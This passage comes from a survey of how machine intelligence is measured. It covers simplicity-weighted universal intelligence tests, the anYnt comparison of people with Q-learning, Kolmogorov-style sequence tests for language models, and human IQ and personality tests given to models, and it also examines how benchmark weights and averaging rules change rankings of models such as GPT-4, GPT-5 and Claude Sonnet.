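The ranking held up when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols the machine could use from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, and when they swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. But these are small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness expect a machine based on the programming language Lisp to give more weight to environments that involve lists, and one based on Prolog to favour logical rules. They describe their result as a single data point, but find it encouraging that BF was the first machine they tried. The expected ranking was fairly easy to get, since several of the agents are improved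 versions of the one before, so a measure could pass this test and still rank very different agents badly.

### How much the short programs count

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* objects that environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine Υ, even though almost all environments are more complex. Almost all are more complex because there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of up to 100 bits, while infinitely many environments need longer ones. The weight of the shorter programs in Υ depends on the machine, and the paper does not calculate it.

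Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid programs to see how long they were. Almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. The spread is much flatter than in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate, which put nearly all the weight on environments of a few bits.

A simplified version of the sampling explains the difference. Suppose each symbol is equally likely to be any of nine instructions or an end marker. An extra instruction cuts the probability of a particular program to a tenth, but there are nine times as many programs of the new length, so the total weight falls by only 10% with each added instruction. Even so, programs with fewer than 30 instructions, which take up to about 100 bits, have about 96% of the total weight. Requiring both a read and a write instruction removes mostly short programs and lowers that share to about 88%, so the objection is close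 to correct for a machine like this one.

It is less clear that this makes the tasks trivial. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found that those with programs shorter than five symbols were not very interesting, but by 30 symbols many seemed "quite incomprehensible". But a long program can be a roundabout way of doing something simple. Legg and Veness know the length of each program they drew, but not whether a shorter one would produce the same environment, so they may be overestimating the complexity of their sample.

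### People against Q-learning

AIQ ranks programs against each other, while the anYnt project, a collaboration between Spanish and Australian researchers, tested both people and a program. For *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues recruited 20 students and staff from a university department. Each person did the same seven exercises as the program, Q-learning.

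Each exercise takes place in a network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around the network by repeating a fixed series of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones. The player chooses where to move on each of 20 to 80 turns, and has to work out which character is which and where each will go. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that did not reveal which character was Good and which was Evil.

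The score is the average reward per turn, between −1 and 1, and random play averages zero. People scored 0.237 on average and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scored lower as the pattern of the characters' moves became more complex, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. So the measure of complexity predicted difficulty to some extent, as it had in the C-test.

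The similar scores counted against the test because Q-learning is a simple algorithm that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider very intelligent. An explicit aim of Insa Cabrera's master's thesis on the project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), was to check whether the difference in scores matched the expected difference in intelligence, which it did not. A supporter of Υ could accept the scores and give up the expectation, since Legg and Hutter allow that some learning algorithms might do almost as well as people. But then Υ would measure something quite different from what most people mean by intelligence.

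The trial also favoured Q-learning in some ways. The researchers chose its settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions in similar environments, while people got only instructions. The trial included 20 people, so it could have missed a modest difference. But longer exercises might not have helped people, because Q-learning benefits from long practice and people already found the most complex patterns very difficult.

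Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame the universal distribution. They argue that it gives high probability to very simple patterns and makes rich interaction impossible even in complex environments. The agents Good and Evil, for example, never respond to what the player does. They wanted a distribution that gave more weight to social skills and to building on earlier knowledge, so some of them proposed the Darwin–Wallace distribution.

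Legg and Veness instead attribute the result to the trial's environments, which were drawn from small networks with random connections rather than from a universal machine. They suspect that such patterns suit algorithms better than people. They are right that the trial was a poor approximation of Υ. It also used one network of each size from three to nine cells, so the smallest networks did not dominate the scores, and people had no significant advantage at any size. The trial is therefore good evidence that this kind of task misses much of human intelligence, but weak evidence about the effect of the steep weights in Υ.

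### Giving complex tasks more weight

One way to deal with the problem of short programs is to exclude environments below some minimum complexity, as Hibbard proposed. This would also make the choice of machine matter less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that it is unclear where to put the minimum, that weak agents need simple environments, and that complex ones take longer to test. The weights would also still fall steeply above the minimum. In the simplified version of BF, excluding programs of up to 100 bits leaves 96% of the remaining weight on those between 100 and 200 bits.

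A minimum would also let in complex environments that are easy in practice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe one with two actions per turn, in which only one sequence of actions leads to the complex part. If that sequence is 20 actions long, an agent that acts at random has about one chance in a million of finding it. Any agent that misses it encounters only a simple environment.

A tester could instead sort tasks into bands and give each band a fixed share of the score, which would change the tasks' weights. Legg and Veness changed only how often their sampler drew programs, to make their estimates more precise. They reduced programs of 10 symbols or fewer from the almost 40% of the sample expected by chance to 20%, then corrected for this in the average, so more complex programs got more computing time but no more weight. The anYnt trial came close to fixed bands, with one exercise for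 each size of network, and it still could not separate people from Q-learning. Bands only help if the tasks in the higher ones call for different abilities.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's own proposal is the *anytime test*, which adapts to the agent and gives an estimate whenever the tester stops it. It works like this:

1. Start with a complexity of 1 and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. Choose an environment of about the current complexity that the agent has not met before, and let the agent act until the time runs out.
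3. Work out its average reward R, between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the complexity by 1 + R/2 and the time limit by 1.5, and return to step 2.

An agent at complexity 8 moves up to 10 if it averages 0.5 and down to 6 if it averages −0.5. Because the time limits start short, the same test can work for fast programs and slow animals without wasting much time. The 35th environment lasts about a second, and the first 35 take about three seconds in total.

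In each environment, random play must earn an average reward of zero, and the agent must always be able to affect its future rewards. The second condition excludes a game of draughts in which every remaining move loses. Complexity is measured with a version of Kt, the measure used in the C-test, based on the longest time the environment's program takes to respond, so environments with long delays count as more complex.

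The final score is the average of all the rewards, so agents of very different ability can receive similar scores. If one agent settles at a complexity of 10 and another at 1,000, because at those levels each gains about as much as it loses, every further environment pulls both averages towards zero, even though the second agent is coping with much more complex tasks. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect rewards to stay positive because large environments contain simple patterns that a good agent can exploit, but they say this still needs to be confirmed for their measure of complexity. Reporting the level an agent reaches would avoid the problem, but they treat that only as extra information. The anYnt trial used a simplified version of the test without the adaptive part, so its results are not evidence about whether adapting helps.

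### Algorithmic tests of language models

Newer tests apply the same theory to language models, which can write programs as well as make predictions. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a sequence of numbers and asks for the shortest program that produces it. A run such as 110, 113, 116, … can be written as a single instruction to count up in threes. The length of a correct program is an upper limit on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity in that programming language, so a better model should find shorter programs.

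Some of the sequences come from real audio, human DNA and Wikipedia text. The rest are synthetic, generated by random programs in a small language designed for the test, with shorter programs more likely. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model wrote a correct program, whatever its length.

| Model | Synthetic | Text | DNA | 8-bit audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
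| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.0 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.3 | 6.5 | 24.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 92.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The first four models rank much as they would on ordinary benchmarks, where larger Llama models also beat smaller ones. But GPT-4o is well ahead of the largest Llama model here, although the two had similar scores on many ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as GPT-4o, although it was much better at competition mathematics. With so few models, this is only rough evidence of how closely the results match ordinary benchmarks.

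The scores on real data are also less impressive than they look. In a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and the largest Llama model, Yoran and colleagues found that more than 95% of those for real data repeated the sequence in some form, compared with only 20% of those for synthetic data. GPT-4o's 54.2% on text therefore mostly reflects accurate copying. Its correct programs were also longer, on average, than the output of gzip, an ordinary compression tool.

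Yoran and colleagues trained SeqCoder-8B, a Llama model, on a million examples from the synthetic generator. For the synthetic sequences it solved, its programs were little more than half as long as gzip's output, but it could do almost nothing with real data. So a specialist scored best on the simplicity-weighted sequences, much as special-purpose programs had done well on IQ-test questions. Keeping the choice of generator private might prevent this, but the generator has to be published if anyone is to be able to reproduce the test.

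SuperARC, a test by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, first appeared in 2025 and was published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. It asks models to continue sequences, or to write formulas and programs that generate them. It estimates the complexity of short sequences from the results of running a very large number of small programs. On binary sequences with a recursive pattern, the forecasting model Lag-Llama predicted the last digit correctly 70% of the time, while two others, TimeGPT-1 and Chronos, barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. When asked for formulas, language models wrote longer and less structured ones as the sequences became more complex, and sometimes just repeated the sequence.

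The rankings here also partly agree with those from ordinary benchmarks. Leading language models beat most others on several tasks. In one set of tasks, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 did relatively well, and models from Meta and Mistral did poorly. But Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that newer versions of a model often did worse than older ones, while newer versions usually do better on ordinary benchmarks. Developers may be training their models for the ordinary benchmarks without improving more general abilities. Or SuperARC may measure a skill that matters little for other tasks. The drop in scores alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

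The comparison with the researchers' own method is harder to interpret. They report that a hybrid system based on the same theory as the test outperformed specialised forecasting models in a simplified example. However, the hybrid's method of estimating complexity was also the gold standard in the prediction task, which gave it an advantage. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, a news item from the corresponding author's university, suggests that AI may need to move towards such hybrids, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. To support that wider claim, the hybrid would have to do well on tasks that someone else chose.

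## The objection that human-referenced measures are anthropocentric

Supporters of simplicity weighting often object that tests built around people are *anthropocentric*, meaning they treat humans as the standard for everything else. Legg and Hutter write that judging machines by their likeness to people is sometimes reasonable, but in other cases "far too limited".

The complaint that human-referenced measures are anthropocentric combines three objections, which count against different uses of these measures. The *scope* objection is that people do only a small fraction of possible tasks, so a human test misses abilities that people lack. The *inference* objection is that a good score on a human test predicts other abilities in a person but may not in a machine. The *scale* objection is that "human level" is an awkward unit for a system that is far above people at some tasks and far below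 them at others.

### Scope: abilities that people lack

Legg and Hutter warn that people who design tests for other species tend to build in their own senses, movements and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who relies on pictures may underrate them.

A program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence does something no unaided person can, but neither the WAIS nor the AGI score based on CHC theory counts this ability. A human-referenced score therefore cannot define intelligence in general, and a low score does not show that a system has few abilities.

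Universal intelligence is no better a measure of such abilities. Legg and Hutter's formula includes protein prediction in principle, but gives such a complex task almost no weight. Anyone who wants a measure to count protein prediction has to add the task and choose a weight for it. Simplicity weighting also neglects environments that contain other agents.

The objection about scope is also irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether a machine can do what people do.

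### Scale: where human level stops working as a unit

An IQ score is a person's rank in a population, converted to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 98% of people score below 130. Among eight billion people, the top rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so higher scores don't correspond to any rank. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, ask what it would mean for a machine to have an IQ of 524. Like Legg and Hutter, they see no standard population of machines on which to base a separate scale.

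Real systems already have this problem. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave six models from 2023 and 2024 an adapted version of the WAIS. They turned the questions into text and images, left out the parts that require drawing or handling blocks, and had clinical psychologists score the answers. The human average for each column is 100.

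| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo's three scores average 112. A person with that average would usually be a little better than most people at all three, but GPT-4 Turbo was near the top of the scale on two and at the bottom on the third. The test also could not rank the six models on general information or on repeating strings of digits, because all six got the highest possible mark on both.

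Galatzer-Levy and colleagues responded by writing harder tests, which they call the AIQ Benchmark (unrelated to the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient). The WAIS uses strings of at most nine digits, while the new tests use strings of up to 1,600 items. But Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 100% on all four of the new memory tests, so models can reach the maximum score on tests designed for machines as quickly as on tests designed for humans.

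The objection about scale therefore rules out expressing a machine's overall ability as an IQ, or using a human test with a ceiling to measure how far it has surpassed people. Evaluators can still say whether a system is above or below the typical adult at a particular ability. For systems far above that level, they can use units that do not depend on a population, such as string length or number of errors.

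### Inference: the 2003 program and Detterman's challenge

Legg and Hutter argued that a bundle of separate routines could get a respectable IQ score yet be useless at everything else. Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe had already built something close to this in 2003. Their small Perl program scored relatively well on many IQ tests, according to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013). As with PERI's success at Block Design, the program's scores were little evidence of how it would do at anything else.

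The argument resumed in 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged AI researchers to prove their claims with IQ tests instead. He proposed that the journal's editorial board and other intelligence researchers assemble a battery of tests. The harder of the challenge's two levels would use tests not disclosed in advance and exclude programs specialised for them.

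Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, agreed that the philosophy behind IQ tests was a much better guide than success at chess or *Jeopardy!*, which are single tasks. They argued against using the tests mainly because unintelligent programs could do well on them, as the 2003 program had. They later added that revising the tests might not help, because examiners would have to keep changing them as the technology improved.

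Keeping the tests secret deals with part of this problem. Practising for an IQ test improves a person's score only to a limited extent, so examiners mainly need to hide the exact questions. But a programmer who knows what kinds of question to expect can write a routine for each. According to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, developers can solve the abstract form of the problem themselves and put the solution into the program. Detterman's battery would therefore have to include unfamiliar kinds of question. Besold and colleagues ask what criteria the board would use to choose them. They suspect that if a machine passed, the board might be tempted to look for tasks that people can do and the machine cannot, much as websites use distorted letters to block bots.

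Detterman's harder level, like Bringsjord and Schimanski's plan to use unseen tests, is still a good answer to the 2003 program. A wide battery makes specialised tricks harder and exposes uneven abilities. If Galatzer-Levy and colleagues had used only the verbal and memory parts of the WAIS, most of their models would have seemed exceptionally intelligent. But even a wide, secret battery cannot show that success on it predicts success at anything else. A century of data shows that it does for people, and somebody would have to collect similar data for machines.

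### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem whenever they give a test to a new group of people. Suppose an arithmetic test consists of word problems in English, and ability is measured on a scale where 0 is average. Native speakers score 50 + 10 × ability. Non-native speakers lose 8 points because of the reading, so they score 42 + 10 × ability. A native speaker and a non-native speaker who both have an ability of 1 then score 60 and 52. The test ranks people correctly within each group, but it underestimates non-native speakers when we compare them with native speakers.

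The test can also fail if a score difference represents different amounts of ability in different groups. If some group's scores follow 50 + 2 × ability, a ten-point gap represents five units of ability in that group but one unit among native speakers.

A test has *measurement invariance* if subjects with the same level of the underlying ability have the same chance of getting each possible score, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that without evidence of this, nobody should read a machine's score as a measurement of the human trait. They compare doing so to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot is dead.

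The digit tests in the WAIS, for example, probably fail to measure working memory in language models. An examiner normally reads the digits aloud, and the person has to hold them in mind. A language model receives them as text that stays in its context window while it answers. A person who could look at a written list would also get nearly everything right, and we would not take that as evidence of exceptional working memory. The models' scores of 139 to 150 may therefore reflect accurate copying more than working memory, at least for these tests.

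Sühr and colleagues give the example of a personality test statement, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the statement had a loading of 0.60 on that trait, so the trait accounted for 36% of the variation in their answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole test 100 times, with settings that let its answers vary, the loading was only 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variation. The statement was almost as closely linked to neuroticism (0.24).

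This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figures describe differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures describe random variation in one system's answers. If we gave one person the test 100 times, the small variations in their answers might not follow the five personality traits either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is disputable. A better check would compare many people with many models.

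### Personality tests given to language models

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) made that comparison with 56 models and 20,993 people. It used a 300-item personality test that includes statements scored in opposite directions. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. This lets researchers separate a trait from a habit of agreeing with everything.

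For example, suppose answers run from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A nervous person might average 4 on the worry statements and 2 on the calm ones. Half the difference between these averages is 1, which puts the person one point above the midpoint of 3 on neuroticism. The mean of the two averages is 3, so there is no sign of bias. A respondent who answers 4 to everything has a difference of zero, so no measurable trait, but a bias of one point towards agreeing.

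People who agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree less with the other, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so a model that agreed more with one kind usually agreed more with the other too. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 statements. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person.

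Other studies have similar findings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which three models agreed with contradictory statements, and their answers did not fit the five-trait structure even when standard reliability statistics looked good. It also describes a tendency to give socially desirable answers, which shifted scores by up to 1.2 standard deviations and was stronger in more capable models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some were negatively correlated with it.

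These results are a strong reason not to infer a model's character from a human questionnaire, but a much weaker reason to distrust tests of ability. A personality question has no right answer, so a habit of agreeing can produce any profile, depending on which statements the test contains. On an arithmetic test, the same habit would mostly produce wrong answers. A model that solves hard arithmetic problems it has not seen before can do arithmetic, whatever its response bias, though it remains uncertain what else it can do.

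### Ability tests given to language models

The WAIS results show how badly a prediction based on human correlations can fail. Suppose verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning correlate at 0.6 in people. Someone with a verbal score of 136 should then have a perceptual score of about 122, give or take 12. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50, which is 72 points below the prediction and six times that margin. Part of the gap may come from difficulty reading the images. If so, the test did not measure the models' reasoning the way it measures people's.

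Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested this by giving models the same algebra puzzles in words and in pictures. In each puzzle, the model had to use balanced scales holding different shapes to work out what would balance another scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the puzzles in words and 28% in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% in both forms. So a large gap that hardly any person would show disappeared within a few generations of models. The researchers describe the models' ability to make sense of a visual scene as largely stagnant, but this is hard to reconcile with Gemini's improvement from 53% to 80% on their test of finding what is missing from a picture.

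Even if the correlations between human test scores do not carry over to models, models' scores may have correlations of their own. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten common benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) finds 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human tests. On these figures, one benchmark score predicts another better in language models than in people, which is a serious reply to the objection about inference.

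However, much of the correlation may come from mixing old models with new ones. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but within one school year the link nearly disappears. Similarly, later models are better than early ones at most things. When Krakauer divided the models by release date and used four benchmarks, the single factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 to early 2024 but only 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group has just four models, so the decline is suggestive at best.

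Sühr and colleagues add that a common factor might only reflect how much computation went into training. The factor could still be useful for prediction, provided that developers do not train for particular tests. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with MMLU, a popular set of exam questions with 1,763 on law and 303 on chemistry. Law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a plain average, so extra training in law raises the score considerably without raising the model's general intelligence by the same amount. Measurement invariance can therefore fail between two language models as well as between models and people.

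The evidence so far supports cautiously using similarly trained models' scores on one text-based benchmark to predict their scores on another, but it does not justify drawing the same conclusions from a machine's score as from a person's.

### The opposite error

The worry so far has been that evaluators credit machines with too much ability, but the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that anthropocentrism can also lead people to credit them with too little. One mistake is to assume that a machine failed because it lacks an ability, when the cause was something incidental, such as the format of the question. Another is to deny that a machine has an ability because it doesn't exercise it the way humans do. For instance, a model that adds numbers correctly by a method quite unlike the one children learn at school is still adding.

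People make the first of these mistakes about one another. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that Stephen Hawking would have done badly on conventional intelligence tests because he could not speak or write at a normal speed. They also mention Kate Allatt, whom others assumed to be in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. They propose keeping the task the same and adapting the *interface*, which is how the subject receives the task and responds to it. The interface must not add or hide information about the task. A written list of digits is therefore a bad interface for a memory test, because it supplies the information that the subject is supposed to remember.

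Millière and Rathkopf's point about unhuman methods makes the digit example harder. If a model can always look back at its context window, perhaps that is its working memory, and refusing to count it would be prejudice. Researchers can decide by looking at what else the model can do. In people, working memory supports tasks such as following a long argument or keeping track of intermediate results. If models that recalled digits better also did these tasks better, and if interfering with the recall made them worse at the tasks, there would be good reason to call the recall working memory. If not, the score would show only that the model can copy digits. Such experiments are easier to run on a model than on a person, because researchers can change the model's input or internal workings and start again each time.

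This also limits the objection about inference. The failure of measurement invariance shows that a score doesn't mean the same thing in machines and people, but machines may still have the ability being tested.

### Which uses of human tests survive

Defenders of human tests point out that no other intelligence tests have been checked against life outcomes. Krakauer cites evidence that g strongly predicts people's educational attainment, job performance and health. Simplicity-weighted tests have no comparable evidence behind them, but that evidence favors human tests only when the subjects are people. Even reaction time correlates with intelligence in humans, and Besold and colleagues see no reason to expect the same of computers.

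A second defence is that many evaluators only want to compare machines with people. This works well when the comparison is about performance on the task itself. If a system translates contracts more accurately than professional translators do, under fair conditions and on a representative sample, it is better at translating those contracts. This conclusion doesn't assume that the system and the translators share a trait, so a failure of measurement invariance doesn't affect it. Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can be informative. They object to inferring from the result that a machine has a human trait or can do a job the test did not cover. A person who passes a bar exam probably knows not to invent a court case, but a language model that passes may still do so.

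One could defend the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues in a similar way. Sühr and colleagues distinguish scores that reflect a hidden cause from scores that are weighted totals. Psychologists who believe in g treat an IQ score as the first kind, because they think g partly causes the answers. A decathlon score is the second kind. It adds up results from ten events, and people can find it useful without believing in a single hidden athletic ability. If the AGI score is like a decathlon score, it can be defended even if machines have no general factor, as long as each part tests what it is supposed to test.

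A drawback of this defence is that an AGI score understood in this way wouldn't predict performance on anything outside its ten domains, just as a decathlon score doesn't predict how well someone will swim.

To use the score for prediction, its supporters would have to compare systems' results on ability tests with what the same systems do in practice, as Jung and colleagues did with tests of attitudes. For example, they could score several dozen systems on the ten domains, have professionals grade the systems' work on jobs that the tests do not cover, and check whether the scores predict the grades among systems released at about the same time. A strong correlation would answer much of the objection about inference for systems of that kind, but the objections about scope and scale would remain.

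## Whether the choice of weights changes the verdict

The choice of weights matters only if different weights would change which system scores highest, or some other conclusion that people draw from the totals. Hendrycks and colleagues published the domain scores behind their AGI score, so anyone can recalculate it with different weights.

### Reweighting GPT-4 and GPT-5

The table rescales each domain so that full marks are 100%. GPT-4 then scores 80% for knowledge, 60% for reading and writing, 40% for mathematics and 0% for reasoning, an average of 45%.

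| Domains that count, equally weighted | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| Vision and hearing | 0% | 50% |
| Working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval | 20% | 27% |

No set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 dominates it. The two are level on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, and GPT-5 leads on the other seven domains. The same is true in finer detail. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, lists the scores for all 47 parts of the ten domains, and GPT-5 is level or ahead on every one. (Many of these parts have pass marks, so there may still be single questions that only GPT-4 gets right.)

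The size of GPT-5's lead depends on the weights. It is zero if only memory storage, memory retrieval and speed count, and 70 points if only reasoning counts. The weights also affect whether GPT-5 seems close to AGI, at 90%, or far from it, at 27%. But a system with full marks in every domain scores 100% under any weights. So as long as every domain counts for something, people who accept the ten domains and their pass marks can agree on whether a system has reached AGI in this sense without agreeing on the weights, though they will disagree about how far away other systems are.

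### Rivals that do not dominate each other

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another over all computable environments, so some weighting can reverse any ranking. Dominance is more common on a short list of tasks, especially when one system is two years newer than the other. Rivals of about the same age are harder to rank this way. Fourati reproduces a table comparing four models on 17 benchmarks, which Google published with its model Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025.

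Gemini 3 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 16 of the 17 benchmarks. Sonnet led only on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, by 77.2% to 76.2%. If the other benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, Sonnet ranks higher overall only when SWE-bench gets more than 94% of the total. Hardly anyone would want such weights, so this ranking is almost as safe as one based on dominance. But Google chose the benchmarks, and a different list could have included more that Sonnet was good at.

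OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat Sonnet on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and had a higher unweighted average, 58.2% to 56.5%. But on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests understanding of what is on a computer screen, Sonnet scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 scored 3.5%. Counting this benchmark twice puts Sonnet ahead, 55.4% to 55.2%. Someone who wanted a model to operate a computer could reasonably give it much more weight than that.

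### The rule for combining scores

An evaluator who has settled the weights still has to choose how to combine the scores. A weighted average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Fourati objects that reasoning depends on working memory, and learning on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one domain should hold the total down. He replaces the average with the *generalised mean*:

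Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and the exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 90% in one domain and 40% in another:

- With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, 65%.
- As p approaches 0, the result approaches the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the n-th root. The square root of 90 × 40 is 60%.
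- With p = −1, the result is the *harmonic mean*, about 55%.
- As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, 40%.

If the second score were zero, the average would be 45%, but the geometric mean would be zero because it multiplies the scores. The harmonic mean would also be zero.

Fourati recalculates the AGI scores for several values of p. He also averages over all the values between −1 and 1, and recommends the result as a single measure. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the total in the table above.)

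| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. It comes to 16% only because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of 10⁻⁶ to keep the calculation stable. The figure therefore depends on the chosen floor as well as on GPT-5's scores, and a floor of 10⁻⁹ would give about 8%.

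The recommended measure depends less on the floor, but it penalizes a single zero heavily. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score about 38%. It would rank below a system that scored 45% in every domain, although most people would find the first system far more capable.

The geometric mean also makes the boundaries between domains matter more. If we merge the three memory domains into one, GPT-5 scores 27% there and no longer has a zero in any domain. Its geometric mean, calculated without a floor, then rises from 0% to about 58%, while its ordinary average rises only from 57% to 65%.

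Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's puzzles, where it scored about 10% and 18% in two settings. He adds that GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a hard set of language tasks. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and an easier test would have matched the ordinary average instead.

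The better argument for a strict rule is that some work needs several abilities at once. Suppose half of an office's tasks need mathematics and the other half need memory. A system that scores 90% in mathematics and zero in memory can do 45% of the work. If every task needs both abilities, the system can do none of them. The right rule therefore depends on how tasks combine abilities, which neither the domain scores nor the weights measure.

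None of these means can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because raising a domain score never lowers the result. But the choice of mean can reverse the order of other models, as the choice of weights can. With equal weights on Google's 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Sonnet but a lower geometric mean (39.7% to 42.3%). The reversal is again due to ScreenSpot-Pro, and without it GPT-5.1 leads on both means.

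### Whether scores rise together

The weights would matter much less if systems that were good at one thing tended to be good at everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between one benchmark and another. Suppose every pair correlates at that level, and two evaluators each average five benchmarks, with none in common. Their totals would correlate at roughly

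5 × 0.73 / (1 + 4 × 0.73) ≈ 0.93.

If the benchmarks correlated at only 0.3, the totals would correlate at about 0.68. So with correlations as high as Epoch AI's, two people who weight the benchmarks quite differently will mostly agree about which models are strong, though they may still disagree about the order of models with similar scores.

Psychologists found g by studying such correlations in people, and several groups have done the same with AI systems. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used 12 tests and a public leaderboard. Because many of the leaderboard's models were close copies of one another, Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates in three ways, which left between 591 and 2,415 models. All three samples showed a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The paper leaves open whether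 the general factor reflects intelligence or only what the models had learned.

Later studies also found a large common factor:

| Study | Tests | Share of variation due to the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 tests, 591 models | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% |
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% |
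| Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |

The studies use different statistical methods, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The number of factors also differs. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three and Epoch AI found two, and attributes the difference to the changing population of models and to benchmark collections that are too narrow. Epoch AI's percentage may be lowest partly because its benchmarks are the most varied, with tests of video, computer use and a factory-building game.

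In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models and found that leaderboard rankings contain substantial noise and that some questions are linked in ways that overall ability does not explain. Linked questions partly repeat each other, so whatever they share gets extra weight in the total.

### A common factor without a common ability

Even if programming and history were completely separate skills, and practice at one never helped with the other, models' scores on the two would correlate across many developers, because some developers have more money to spend on both. A developer with ten times its rival's budget that spent it on both skills would build a model that was better at both.

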